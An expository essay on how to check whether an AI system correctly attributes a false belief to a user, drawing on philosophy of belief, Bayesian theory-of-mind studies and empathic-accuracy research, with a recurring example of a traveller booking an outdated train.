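# Checking whether a machine is right that a person holds a false belief

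## What has to be true for a false-belief attribution to be correct

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to oneself and others. Bambini and Lecce (2025), in *At the heart of human communication*, note that research on it has concentrated on young children, partly because psychologists have a widely accepted test for that age, the false-belief task. Huang and Liu (2024) describe one version in *Verbal Perceptual Prompts Facilitate Children’s Sensitivity to False Beliefs*. A child hears about someone who puts a toy in Box 1 and leaves. While he is away, somebody else moves the toy to Box 2. The child then has to say where he will look when he comes back. Children of about four or five tend to answer "Box 1", which shows they understand that people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

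AI assistants now face a version of this problem with real people. When a user asks for something that makes little sense given the facts, the assistant has to work out whether she has made a mistake, and which one. The author of the toy story decides what the character saw, and therefore what the right answer is, but nobody does that for a real user. To check whether the assistant was right about her, someone has to find out what she believed.

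### The 9:10 train

Suppose a user tells her assistant to book the 9:10 train for an 11:00 meeting. Under the old timetable, the 9:10 arrived in good time, but it now arrives at 11:20. The assistant concludes that she believes the old timetable still applies.

That conclusion is a false-belief attribution, the claim that a person believes something that isn't true. It contains three separate claims.

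- About the world: the 9:10 arrives at 11:20, too late for the meeting.
- About her: she takes it to arrive before 11:00.
- About the link between them: this mistake is why she asked for the 9:10.

The machine may be right that she believes the old timetable but wrong that this belief led her to book the 9:10. Perhaps a colleague will be on it, and she would have booked it even if she had known it would arrive late. Telling her the new arrival time would then correct her belief without changing the booking.

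The attribution may also fail altogether if the request has another explanation. She may know about the 11:20 arrival and accept being late. The meeting may have moved to noon without anyone updating the calendar, in which case the assistant has the stale information. Or she may have typed "the 9:10" out of habit, without ever considering the arrival time.

All of these people send the same message. The same difficulty underlies an old objection to defining beliefs by outward behaviour, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates with an umbrella. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also thinks it will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. If she didn't mind getting wet, she might leave it at home while still expecting rain. In the train case, people with different beliefs behave the same way because their desires differ too.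 A request is evidence about a combination of beliefs and desires, so the assistant can infer a belief from it only by assuming what the person wants.

### False belief and the states that resemble it

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. People can believe something without thinking about it, as most adults believe that they have heads. Huang and Liu define a false belief as one that does not correspond with objective reality, although the person who holds it thinks that it does.

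Ignorance is having no belief on the question either way. An ignorant traveller and a mistaken one both lack the correct arrival time, but the mistaken one believes a wrong time, which affects what else she would do. She would give the old time if asked, arrange to meet a colleague for coffee before the meeting, and be surprised to see 11:20 on the departure board. The ignorant traveller would look the time up and not be surprised by the answer. So a system needs more than evidence that the user lacks the right belief to show that she holds the wrong one.

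This complicates the case where she never considered the arrival time, because "never considered" covers several conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes occurrent belief, which is before the mind at the moment, from dispositional belief, which a person keeps while thinking about something else. If she took the 9:10 every week last year, she may still remember the old arrival time, even though it did not cross her mind as she typed, and in that case she has the false belief. Or she may remember only that the 9:10 is the train for eleven o'clock meetings, which implies that it gets in before eleven. Some philosophers say a person implicitly believes whatever she can swiftly derive from her explicit beliefs. On this view, someone who believes there are eight planets also believes there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. But swiftness is a matter of degree,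 so no sharp line separates what she already believed from what she would have concluded only once somebody raised the subject. If she is new to the city and picked the train by its departure time alone, she is simply ignorant of the arrival time.

A plan can also fail when the beliefs behind it are true. Say she has read in one email that the train arrives at 11:20 and in another that the meeting starts at 11:00, but has not put the two together. She is right about both times. She probably does hold a false belief, that the 9:10 will get her there on time, because on a common account people typically form an intention to do something when they want a result and believe the action will bring it about. But that is not the belief the assistant attributed to her. An attribution has to name the proposition believed. An assessor who settles for "she was mistaken about something" will credit the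 system with a success when it has misdescribed her mistake. That matters here because she doesn't need to be told anything about the timetable.

Mistaken guiding principles are a different case. Suppose she holds that arriving twenty minutes late to an internal meeting is acceptable. Her manager may think this a bad principle, but checking a timetable would not show it to be false. Philosophers say that beliefs have a "direction of fit", meaning that they are supposed to match the world, so a person whose belief doesn't match it has made an error. Wanting something that is not the case is not an error of that kind. A principle about lateness seems closer to a want than to a belief, though philosophers dispute whether principles of conduct can be true or false. Some principles do depend on facts. If she thinks lateness is acceptable because nobody minds, but in fact everybody does, she has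 a false belief about her colleagues rather than about the train.

Two more states are easily mistaken for belief, and the first is partial confidence. Philosophers and economists often measure confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and tie it to betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief of 0.75, and should pay up to $0.75 for a bet that returns $1 if it is open. Our traveller might be 0.6 confident that the old timetable still holds. No agreed threshold settles whether she believes it, and it is not clear that any threshold could. Many people find it natural to say that someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery does not believe she will lose, however close to 1 her confidence is, but does believe things she is less sure of, such as that her son is at school.

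The other state is acceptance, which means treating a matter as settled in order to act. A scientist can accept a theory as a basis for research without thinking it literally true. The traveller can suspect that the timetable has changed and still base her request on the old one, without believing it, because she expects the assistant to check.

### Checking the train and checking the person

The claim about the world can be checked by ordinary fact-checking, without the traveller's help. Anyone can look up the 9:10 and ring the organiser to confirm the meeting. The claim about her belief needs other evidence, because facts about trains don't establish what she took the arrival time to be. A system could detect every false statement it is shown and still be poor at telling who believes which. The claim about the link is even harder to check, since it concerns what she would have requested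 had she known.

The target is the person whose belief is in question, here the traveller. An observer is a third party, human or machine, who infers the target's belief, as the assistant does. Ground truth is what the target actually believed at the time in question. If the traveller learns of the change a minute after sending her request, her new belief is not the ground truth for that request. A criterion is the measurement used in place of ground truth to score the attribution. It might be her answer to a question, what she does on seeing the new arrival time, or, very often, the opinion of other people who read the exchange. A score measures how well the system matches the criterion. Whether it also measures how well the system matches what the traveller believed depends on how closely the criterion follows ground truth, which can't be determined from the score alone.

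An observer has evidence besides the request. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) sets out the rules people ordinarily use to attribute beliefs to each other. By default, they credit someone with every truth that is relevant to her interests and that her experience has made available. This is why people doubt someone who says "I didn't know the gun was loaded" after watching somebody load it. A false belief needs what Dennett calls a "special genealogy", an account of how the error arose, such as through an illusion, a failing memory or a deliberate fraud. That account will consist mostly of true beliefs. The traveller's would be that she correctly remembers last year's timetable and that it was reliable, but never saw the notice of the change.

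This gives the observer something to check, namely whether the notice reached the traveller. It also sets a presumption against attributing a false belief to her. Dennett guesses that all but a small portion of a person's beliefs, perhaps less than ten percent, are truths that his default rule would cover, though he offers the figure in passing and without a count. Still, an observer who follows his rules should ask whether the traveller knows something about her meeting before concluding that she is wrong about her train. Even if the notice reached her, she may have forgotten it, since Dennett grants that people forget even important things.

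### Whether there is always a fact about what she believes

When we speak of ground truth, we assume that some fact makes the attribution right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about what that fact is, and on some accounts there is occasionally no such fact.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind, ready for use in reasoning and planning. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, took the representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought. Dennett compares asking what someone believes, on this view, to asking whether she has a particular virus. An outsider may have to guess, but the answer is a fact about her internal state, and we could find it with a good enough science of the brain even if she refused to speak. This account best suits anyone building an answer key, because it makes the correct answer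 depend on whether the traveller has the old arrival time stored in the right way.

Dispositionalists care less about what is stored than about how a person is disposed to act and react. On their view, someone believes that the train arrives before eleven if she is disposed to act and react as though it does, such as by saying so, planning around it, and being surprised to learn otherwise. Recent versions of the view include private reactions, so someone who hides her opinion still has it. A person can have some of these dispositions and lack others, and Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) argues that this happens often. In such cases, it is not quite accurate to say either that she believes the proposition or that she doesn't.

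One of his later examples is very close to the train. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he will need another route. The next morning he drives towards the closed bridge, and the morning after that he does it again. Now suppose the traveller read the notice about the timetable, understood it, and asked for the 9:10 anyway out of habit. Does she believe the old timetable? Schwitzgebel lists four answers that other philosophers have given to cases of this general kind, and they would mark the assistant differently:

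| Position | What she believes | The assistant's attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Belief follows her considered judgment | The new timetable only | Wrong |
| Belief follows her conduct | The old timetable only | Right |
| Belief shifts back and forth | The old one at some moments, the new one at others | Depends on the moment |
| She holds contradictory beliefs | Both | Right, but incomplete |

Aaron Zimmerman defends going by considered judgment by pointing out that it would be odd to call an absent-minded person ignorant or to try to argue him out of his error. Schwitzgebel agrees, but replies that other responses to a false belief still fit. We can remind Ben of the evidence he is neglecting, and Ben can kick himself for thinking the bridge was open. Schwitzgebel concludes that a careful description should spell out what the person is and is not inclined to do, without ascribing or denying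 the belief. A plain yes or no may still serve a narrow purpose. "She thinks it's the old timetable" is a fair summary for someone predicting which train she will ask for tomorrow, but it would mislead someone investigating whether the operator told her.

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, does not object in principle to in-between states but argues that Schwitzgebel's examples don't show that any exist. Such cases could instead be described as middling degrees of confidence, but Schwitzgebel thinks a single number is often inadequate because people can fall short of full belief in several different respects. A middling degree of confidence does seem a poor fit for Ben, who would say without hesitation that the bridge is closed if asked. On representationalism, Schwitzgebel holds that a stored representation counts as a belief only if it plays the right role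 in someone's thinking, and that it can play that role partly, so in-between cases should arise on that account too. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject his earlier claim that dispositionalists can handle such cases and representationalists cannot.

On the third account, a person believes whatever the best interpretation of her assigns to her. For Dennett, the best interpretation is the one that best predicts her behaviour as a whole, so she believes the old timetable if that interpretation includes the belief. Donald Davidson started from language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that he thought an interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and what she believes together, because neither can be known without the other. The interpreter starts by assuming that she is mostly right, which is called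 the principle of charity. The train request raises a small version of this problem. If "the 9:10" is her name for whichever morning train gets her in before eleven, then her mistake is about which train the name now fits, and she may have no false belief about when the train leaving at 9:10 arrives.

Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation will always fit all the evidence, and he did not attribute this to limits on what interpreters can know. He thought it fairly harmless, since two good interpretations are like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature without contradicting each other.

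In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact about which of two competing interpretations describes a person's real beliefs. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman named Ella. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs but differ on details, and they bet on what she will do. Each wins some bets, and neither finds a pattern in his losses that would let him improve. They may even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett argues that even then, one correct prediction need not show whose interpretation was better, because both have always dismissed some of their misses as noise.

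Dennett insists that interpretations can be plainly wrong. He says the sign of a wrong one is that defending it takes ever more far-fetched additions, such as that she saw the bullets but took them for chocolates in foil. In *True Believers* he had also called radically different but equally good interpretations of human beings "practically negligible". So an interpretationist, like a representationalist, would expect one answer for most travellers who ask for the 9:10. The exceptions are people like Ben. An answer key that allows only "believes it" and "does not" will give a definite verdict on them where Schwitzgebel would say there is none.

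## What agreement with human observers shows

When nobody can find out what the target believed, an assessor can show other people the same behaviour and ask what they think the target believed. Observer agreement is how closely a model's attributions match theirs. It is the usual measure of success for Bayesian theory of mind (BToM), a family of models that infer beliefs and desires by finding which ones would make the observed actions sensible. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested one such model on a story about a student looking for lunch.

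### From a walk across campus to a belief

Three food trucks visit the student's campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. From his office door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

People who watch this say he likes Mexican food best and set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. So they attribute to him a desire for something that isn't in the picture and a false belief about where it is.

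The model reaches the same answer by simulating the student and then reasoning backwards from what he did. The simulation starts with his percept, which is whatever lies in his line of sight. It then updates his belief, represented as a set of probabilities, one for each thing that might be in the far spot. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), an earlier version of the study, gives the rule that his new confidence in a possibility is proportional to his old confidence multiplied by the probability of seeing what he saw if that possibility were real. Once he sees the Lebanese truck, his confidence in "Mexican" drops to about zero.

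Then he chooses an action. Each truck has a value for him and each step subtracts a small amount, so every action has an expected value given his beliefs. The model uses a softmax rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected value), so he doesn't always take the best one. If β is zero he moves at random, and as β grows he takes the best action more often.

An observer sees only the actions and has to run all this in reverse. Bayes' rule does that:

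Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the student's action, D his desires, P his percept and S the situation. B₀ is his belief before he looked, B₁ is his belief afterwards, and B on the left stands for both. From right to left, the terms are the observer's starting assumptions, the probability that the student sees P in that situation, the probability that he then comes to believe B₁, and the probability that someone with that belief and those desires would act as he did. The full model repeats the calculation over the whole path.

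In a simplified example with invented numbers, the Korean truck is 5 steps away and worth 40 to the student, the Mexican truck is worth 60, and each step subtracts 1. Going straight to the Korean truck is worth 35. Reaching the far spot takes 20 steps, so the detour is worth 40 if the Mexican truck is there. If it isn't, he has to walk another 15 steps back to the Korean truck, and the trip is worth 5. A student who is 95 percent sure of finding the Mexican truck expects 38.25 from the detour and should take it, but one who is 20 percent sure expects 12 and should go straight to the Korean truck.

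The value of β determines how much an observer can conclude from a single walk. With β at 0.1, the confident student makes the detour with probability 0.581 and the doubtful one with probability 0.091. An observer who started with no idea which student he was watching should then be 86 percent sure, after seeing the detour, that it was the confident one. With β at 1, the same detour would make him practically certain.

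How sure the student must be for the detour to be worthwhile also depends on how much he wants the Mexican truck. If he values it at 60, he must be at least 86 percent sure the truck is there. If he values it at 100, 40 percent is enough. As in the umbrella problem, the same action fits different combinations of belief and desire, so the model infers the two together.

### The food-truck experiment

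Baker and colleagues showed 16 people from MIT's pool of research participants a series of animations in which a triangle, representing the student, moved around a grid. After each animation, the participants used seven-point scales to rate how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The results exclude a seventeenth participant, who had not understood the instructions.

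The researchers then correlated the model's output with the average ratings. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Across 73 scenarios, the model reached 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. They ran three simpler models for comparison:

| Model | How it differs | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
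| TrueBelief | The student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

If the participants had simply reported where the trucks were, the TrueBelief model would have matched their answers about the student's beliefs well. It didn't match them at all, so the participants were attributing false beliefs to the student.

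MotionHeuristic, in the last row, does not represent beliefs or desires. It uses ten fitted weights to turn cues such as "he moved towards that spot" directly into ratings, yet it did about as well as the full model on beliefs. A score near 0.78 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a system works out what anyone believes. Baker and colleagues point out that the heuristic did worst of all on desires and that its belief predictions fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation inside each. In a second experiment, 176 people inferred the positions of three food carts from a customer's path, and the heuristic scored 0.61 against the full model's 0.91. These results are good evidence for the full model as an account of how people reason. They also show that correlation is a lenient measure, since the heuristic scored 0.77 on beliefs even though its predictions covered too narrow a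 range. Even halving every probability a system reports would not change its correlation.

There is a more basic problem with using these numbers to judge a system that reads real people, which is that the triangle never believed anything. The researchers drew its path from a design that crossed starting points, buildings, trucks and routes, so there was no student whose belief the 16 participants could have got right or wrong. If all the participants had made the same mistake, the data would not have revealed it, and a model that also made it would have scored higher.

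They also fitted β to the participants' judgments, and the best value was 2.5. To guard against tuning it to accidents of the sample, they repeatedly chose β on one random part of the scenarios and tested the model on the rest. But the held-out ratings came from the same 16 people, so if those people drew conclusions that were too strong or too weak, the fitting would have built the same error into the model. Researchers can avoid fitting β by choosing it in advance. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, a 2026 paper on when people learn by watching others, fixed β at 0.5 beforehand, kept it the same in all four experiments and never fitted it to human behaviour. However, a β chosen in advance may still be wrong for the people a system will meet.

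Baker and colleagues excluded five of the original 78 scenarios from the analysis because these did not fit the assumption of rational agency. The 2011 paper explains that in those five, the student went round the building one way when the other way was shorter whatever he believed or wanted, so the model could not sensibly explain his route. Participants still rated his beliefs, and these five scenarios accounted for most of the largest gaps between model and people in the 2011 results.

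Dropping them makes sense in a study of how people interpret rational action, but an assistant can't drop users who behave oddly. The softmax rule allows for random mistakes, but mistakes made out of habit aren't random. If someone mistakenly types "the 9:10" because she has typed it every week for a year, the model can't represent that kind of mistake and will tend to explain her request by attributing to her a belief that would justify it.

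### Scoring sentences about belief

The food-truck participants rated three fixed possibilities, but people normally describe beliefs in sentences, such as "she thinks it might be in the other box". *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extends BToM to handle such sentences. Its model, LaBToM, uses a language model to translate each sentence into a logical formula, then turns the formula into a claim about probabilities. "The player believes the box is empty" becomes the claim that the player gives "the box is empty" a probability of at least 0.75. The threshold is 0.20 for "might" and 0.95 for "certain". A BToM model then computes from the player's actions how likely the claim is to be true.

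The player is a puzzle-game character who must find keys hidden in boxes, open doors with them and reach one of four gems. One group of participants watched 20 animations and wrote sentences about what the player believed. About 200 others rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true. LaBToM's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.76, or 0.81 when the researchers supplied correct translations by hand. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 0.52 at best. The researchers had fitted both β and the word thresholds to the ratings, but the thresholds mattered little. With the worst thresholds in the range they had searched, the correlation was still 0.71.

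Participants earned a bonus for correctly guessing which gem the player was after. The designers could score these guesses because they had given the player a goal, but they had no answer key for the sentences about belief.

Ying and colleagues also list cases where LaBToM and the participants disagreed. In one scenario, the player goes to box 1 first, looking for a red key. Based on this move, the model assigns zero probability to the statement that he initially thought the red key was most likely in box 2, but participants' ratings of that statement went up. The researchers attribute the difference to the limits of human reasoning, since ruling out the statement takes several steps. If they are right, using human ratings as the criterion lowered the model's score here because it carried the reasoning further than the participants did.

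Another disagreement concerns the word "know". LaBToM defines knowledge as true belief, so a player who walks confidently to the right box may count as knowing what is inside. The participants said that the player didn't know, apparently because he hadn't looked. For sentences about what the player knew at the start, the correlation between LaBToM and the participants was only 0.31, even when the sentences were translated correctly. This may reflect a difference over what "know" means rather than over the player's state of mind.

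The participants also seem to have ignored base rates. A base rate is the share of cases in which something is true before any evidence comes in. "He believes there is a red key in box 1 or box 2" has a higher base rate than "he believes there is a red key in box 1", because more arrangements of the keys make it true. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of LaBToM, compared a model that used base rates with one that gave every sentence a starting probability of 50%. The second model matched people better, at 0.92 against 0.86, and LaBToM also starts at 50% for this reason. The player in the earlier study always knew where the keys were, so that study did not test false beliefs.

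The researchers call this "quite reasonable" as a way of talking, since people may not want to say that someone believes something until they have some evidence of it. Using it to decide whether a user is mistaken could lead to large errors. Suppose that 5 in every 100 travellers who ask for the 9:10 still believe the old timetable, and that some feature is four times as likely to appear in their requests as in the others'. The probability that a traveller whose request has this feature holds the false belief is 80 percent if we start from 50-50, but 17 percent if we start from the actual 5 percent. Observers who start from 50-50 would reward a system for reporting 80 percent.

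### The belief that explains the action

An observer has to choose which of a person's many beliefs to mention. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) studied how people make this choice. Their 41 participants watched a player search boxes for keys and then ranked three statements about what the player believed.

The researchers tried to predict the rankings from several properties of the statements. The first was accuracy, the probability that the statement is true, which a BToM model computes from the player's moves. The second was informativity, or how much the statement would tell a listener who could see the boxes but had drawn no conclusions from the player's moves. The third was causal relevance, which combines how likely the player would have been to act differently if he had not held the belief with how likely he would have been to act as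 he did if he had held it. This measure also adjusts for how usual the belief would be in his position, so that beliefs he was bound to have anyway don't get high scores.

Suppose the player looks inside box 2, finds it empty, and walks to box 1. "He believes box 2 is empty" is almost certainly true. "He thinks there is a blue key in box 1" is less certain, but it sounds much more like an answer to "What is he thinking?" because it explains why he is walking to box 1.

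Of the three measures, causal relevance correlated most strongly with the participants' rankings, at 0.81, and adding accuracy raised that only to 0.82. Accuracy alone correlated at 0.36 and informativity at 0.43, while the two together reached 0.68. When the researchers split the participants into two halves, the average rankings of the halves correlated at 0.94, so careless answers don't explain the low figure for accuracy.

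The study does not show that people are indifferent to whether an attribution is true. The researchers asked participants which description they would be most likely to give, and which felt "most natural to say". They also chose only plausible statements, because they expected that people would otherwise prefer true ones to false ones. With only plausible options, accuracy could make less difference to what participants chose.

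Still, the result matters to anyone who uses human attributions as an answer key. A traveller might believe the old timetable but want the 9:10 because a colleague will be on it. An observer who knows about the colleague may say "she thinks her colleague is on that train" and never mention the timetable, because it doesn't explain her choice. A system that reported her false belief would then be right but get no credit. An observer who doesn't know about the colleague will find her belief in the old timetable a very natural explanation. She does hold that belief, but he would find the same explanation just as natural for a traveller who wanted the train for the same reason and knew the new arrival time.

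The wording of the question strongly affects what agreement among observers shows, and high agreement doesn't make up for a badly chosen question. The 41 participants agreed with each other at 0.94 about which descriptions they would give. Participants in the LaBToM study rated how likely each sentence was to be true, which is much closer to what a validator needs. An assessor who has to use observers should ask them separately whether the target holds the belief and whether it led to the action, rather than ask for the best description of what the target was thinking.

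### What the models were built to do

None of this is a criticism of the models as psychology. Baker and colleagues say they aim to "reverse-engineer human mental state inferences". For that purpose, human judgments are the right thing to predict, and a report of the triangle's own beliefs would add nothing, even if one were possible. If people are systematically wrong about each other, a good model of how they attribute beliefs should be wrong in the same way.

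*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) discusses a classic puzzle in which a box labelled as candy contains a pencil, and a friend who hasn't looked inside has to guess the contents. A model written in memo, a programming language for modelling what people think about each other's thoughts, can predict that the friend will say "candy", which is also what adults predict. A cut-down version called memo-junior cannot represent false beliefs, and the closest model available in it predicts "pencil". That answer is wrong, but three-year-olds give it too, so the model succeeds as a model of three-year-olds.

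Baker and colleagues suggest why agreement with human observers might sometimes be indirect evidence of accuracy. Walking efficiently towards food is a very old problem, and people may be good both at doing it and at reading it in others. In such settings, they write, observers' inferences could be "not only rational but veridical", meaning true. This conjecture is reasonable, but their experiment wasn't designed to test it. They also warn that people might carry the same assumptions into situations where others don't plan well. A BToM model could then correctly describe observers as assuming rationality, even though the people they observe are not rational. Booking trains and filling in forms seem closer to those situations than to walking towards food.

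The change of meaning tends to happen when other researchers put the models to practical use. In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) want artificial assistants that can understand their users. They accurately report that the evidence for BToM comes from correlating the model's inferences with human ratings of invented scenarios, often with parameters fitted to make the correlation as high as possible. Because the correlation is high, they then assume that BToM models are "appropriate for inferring mental states from behavior". But the correlation measures how closely the models match observers, not how accurately they infer the mental states of the person observed. To their credit, they openly call this an assumption, and they go on to test their models on the movements of real people in mazes, which is a different kind of check.

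The shift is harder to notice in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The review lists the food-truck study among the experiments for machine theory of mind and describes the task as inferring the agent's desires and beliefs from its path. That fairly describes what both the participants and the model were doing. But a reader who sees it in a survey of machine abilities, next to a statement that such models are expected to "accurately infer human mental states", could easily take 0.78 as a measure of how accurately the model inferred them.

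How much the score could tell us about accuracy also depends on how well the observers' judgments correlate with what the targets believed. If *a* is the model's correlation with the observers and *b* is the observers' correlation with the truth, the model's correlation with the truth can lie anywhere between ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). In the food-truck study, *a* was 0.78. If *b* were 0.5 and the model tracked the truth only through its resemblance to the observers, its correlation with the truth would be 0.39. But the formula allows anything from −0.15, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.93, which would make the model far more accurate than the observers. Even if *b* were 0.8, the range would run from 0.25 to almost 1. The food-truck ratings can't be used to calculate *b*, because the targets had no beliefs of their own.

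## How accurately people judge what others think

Researchers can estimate how accurately observers judge a real person's thoughts by asking that person what she thought and comparing her answer with the observers' guesses. Psychologists have done this since about 1990, though mostly with passing thoughts and feelings rather than beliefs about things like timetables.

### The empathic accuracy procedure

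William Ickes and his colleagues developed the best-known method for measuring people's ability to judge what others think. They called this ability empathic accuracy. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method works.

1. Researchers film the target while she talks with someone or answers questions.
2. The target watches the recording and reports what she was thinking or feeling at certain points. The researchers either stop the recording at fixed intervals or let her stop it wherever she remembers having a thought.
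3. An observer watches the same recording with the same stops and writes down his best guess each time. He may be the other person in the conversation or a stranger who sees the film later.
4. Independent coders compare each guess with the target's report and score the similarity on a three- or four-point scale.

Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues (2016), in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, measured how accurately partners judged each other's thoughts and feelings in 155 couples who had been together for 12 years on average. Each couple spent 11 minutes discussing a problem in their relationship, and then the partners watched the recording separately. Every 90 seconds the software paused the recording and asked them what they had been thinking and feeling in the last ten seconds, and what they thought their partner had been. Trained judges gave a guess 2 points if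 its content was essentially the same as the partner's report, 1 if it was similar and 0 if it was different.

The men earned 20.33 percent of the available points for thoughts, and the women earned 19.27 percent. Both groups scored between 21 and 22 percent for feelings. The highest-scoring man reached 55 percent on thoughts, and at least one man scored zero.

The men's score of 20 percent is the share of possible points they won, not the share of thoughts they guessed correctly. Pausing an 11-minute recording every 90 seconds gives seven thoughts to guess, worth up to 14 points in total. The average man won just under three points, which he could do with one correct guess and one near miss, or with three near misses.

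The scores are low partly because the task is hard. A partner could be thinking about almost anything, so a blind guess would score very low. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) sums up the research by saying that people infer each other's thoughts "not very accurately" but better than chance. The couples were also arguing, and earlier studies suggest that partners sometimes read each other less accurately when the truth would threaten the relationship.

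We can't apply the 20 percent figure directly to false-belief attributions, because the procedure asks what the target was thinking at a given moment. The traveller could believe the old timetable without thinking about it as she typed. She would then honestly leave it out of her report, and an observer who attributed that belief to her would score zero despite being right. The scores may also be too high, because a target who watches herself on film may partly infer what she was thinking from the same evidence the observer uses. A later section discusses how far to trust such reports.

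Observers depend heavily on what the target says. In two experiments that Hodges and Kezer review, people who only heard the target did about as well as people who also saw her, and both did much better than people who saw her without hearing her words. In one of these experiments, people who read a transcript did worse than the listeners but better than those who only saw her. Someone who labels chat logs, like the transcript readers, has only the text. Observers also do better when targets say aloud what they are thinking. That may help less with false beliefs, since people seldom state what they take for granted. For example, the traveller asked for a train but never mentioned when she thought it would arrive.

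Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025), in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, discuss a case closer to false-belief attribution. In a lesson on fractions, a pupil looked at an arrow pointing to 3/4 on a number line and called it 7/8. Her teacher took this to be a common misconception, in which pupils count all the dashes on the line instead of starting from zero. Teachers make such inferences all the time, but Schroeder and colleagues know of no study that has compared a teacher's inferences during a lesson with what the pupils said they were thinking.

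### Tests with an agreed answer

Most tests of theory of mind don't consult the person whose thoughts are being judged. According to *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* (Conway, Catmur and Bird, 2019), test writers usually decide the correct answers by "rational consensus". The paper's example is a false-belief task in which Anne moves Sally's ball from Sally's basket to Anne's box, and the agreed answer is that Sally will look in the basket.

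Suppose Sally is suspicious and expects Anne to steal from her. She might go straight to Anne's box. An observer who knew this about her could predict it, but the tester would mark his answer wrong. Conway and colleagues argue that accurate inference depends on knowing what kind of mind the other person has, and a test with an anonymous character doesn't provide that information. They also distinguish representing a mental state from inferring it accurately. Someone who attributes the wrong belief to Sally is still thinking about her beliefs, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean he lacks theory of mind.

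Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022) take the objection further in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*. Fictional characters have no mental states, so an "accurate" answer can only mean one that most people give or one that the test's designers consider logical. Film doesn't solve the problem, because it is unclear whether the viewer should infer what the character is meant to be thinking or what the actor was really thinking. A language model's good results on such tests show that it gives the agreed answer, but not how often it would be right about a user.

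Long and colleagues designed their Interview Task to avoid this. They filmed eight people in mock job interviews, with each person playing the interviewer once and the candidate once. Halfway through and at the end of each interview, both people privately used sliders to answer questions such as how well each of them had performed and what they believed the other thought of them. Then 55 observers watched the films and guessed where the interviewers and candidates had put the sliders. The error was the distance between the guess and the person's own answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

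These questions come closer to belief than passing thoughts do. The design can also identify real false beliefs, although that was not its purpose. If a candidate reports that the interviewer thought highly of her and the interviewer reports otherwise, she was wrong about his opinion. As Conway and colleagues would expect, observers' errors about a target's personality predicted their errors about that target's mental states.

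### Imagining what someone thinks, and asking

Telling annotators to imagine the user's perspective may not make their labels more accurate. Across 25 experiments, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, found no consistent evidence that this kind of instruction helped participants understand other people better. When the researchers described various tests of interpersonal understanding to 336 people, about two-thirds predicted that the instruction would improve performance.

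The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted on a seven-point scale how much the other would agree with 20 opinion statements. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

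| What the predictor did first | Exact matches out of 20 | Matches the predictor expected | Correlation with the partner's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 | 0.50 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 | 0.39 |
| Asked about the even-numbered items | 7.43 | 14.45 | 0.65 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered items | 6.35 | 13.53 | 0.66 |
| Asked about every item | 8.60 | 14.80 | 0.81 |

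Picking numbers at random would give about 2.9 exact matches, so partners who only guessed did better than chance. Those who had asked about everything still missed more than half, because they had heard answers in words and had to turn them into exact numbers. The correlation of 0.81 better reflects how much they had learned. Predictors who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The researchers expected this because the opinions in the questionnaire were meant to be unrelated.

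The predictors thought they had 13.71 answers exactly right on average, but they had 6.20. Those who expected to get more exactly right were not reliably more accurate. An assessor therefore can't fix a set of human labels by keeping only the ones the annotators feel sure about.

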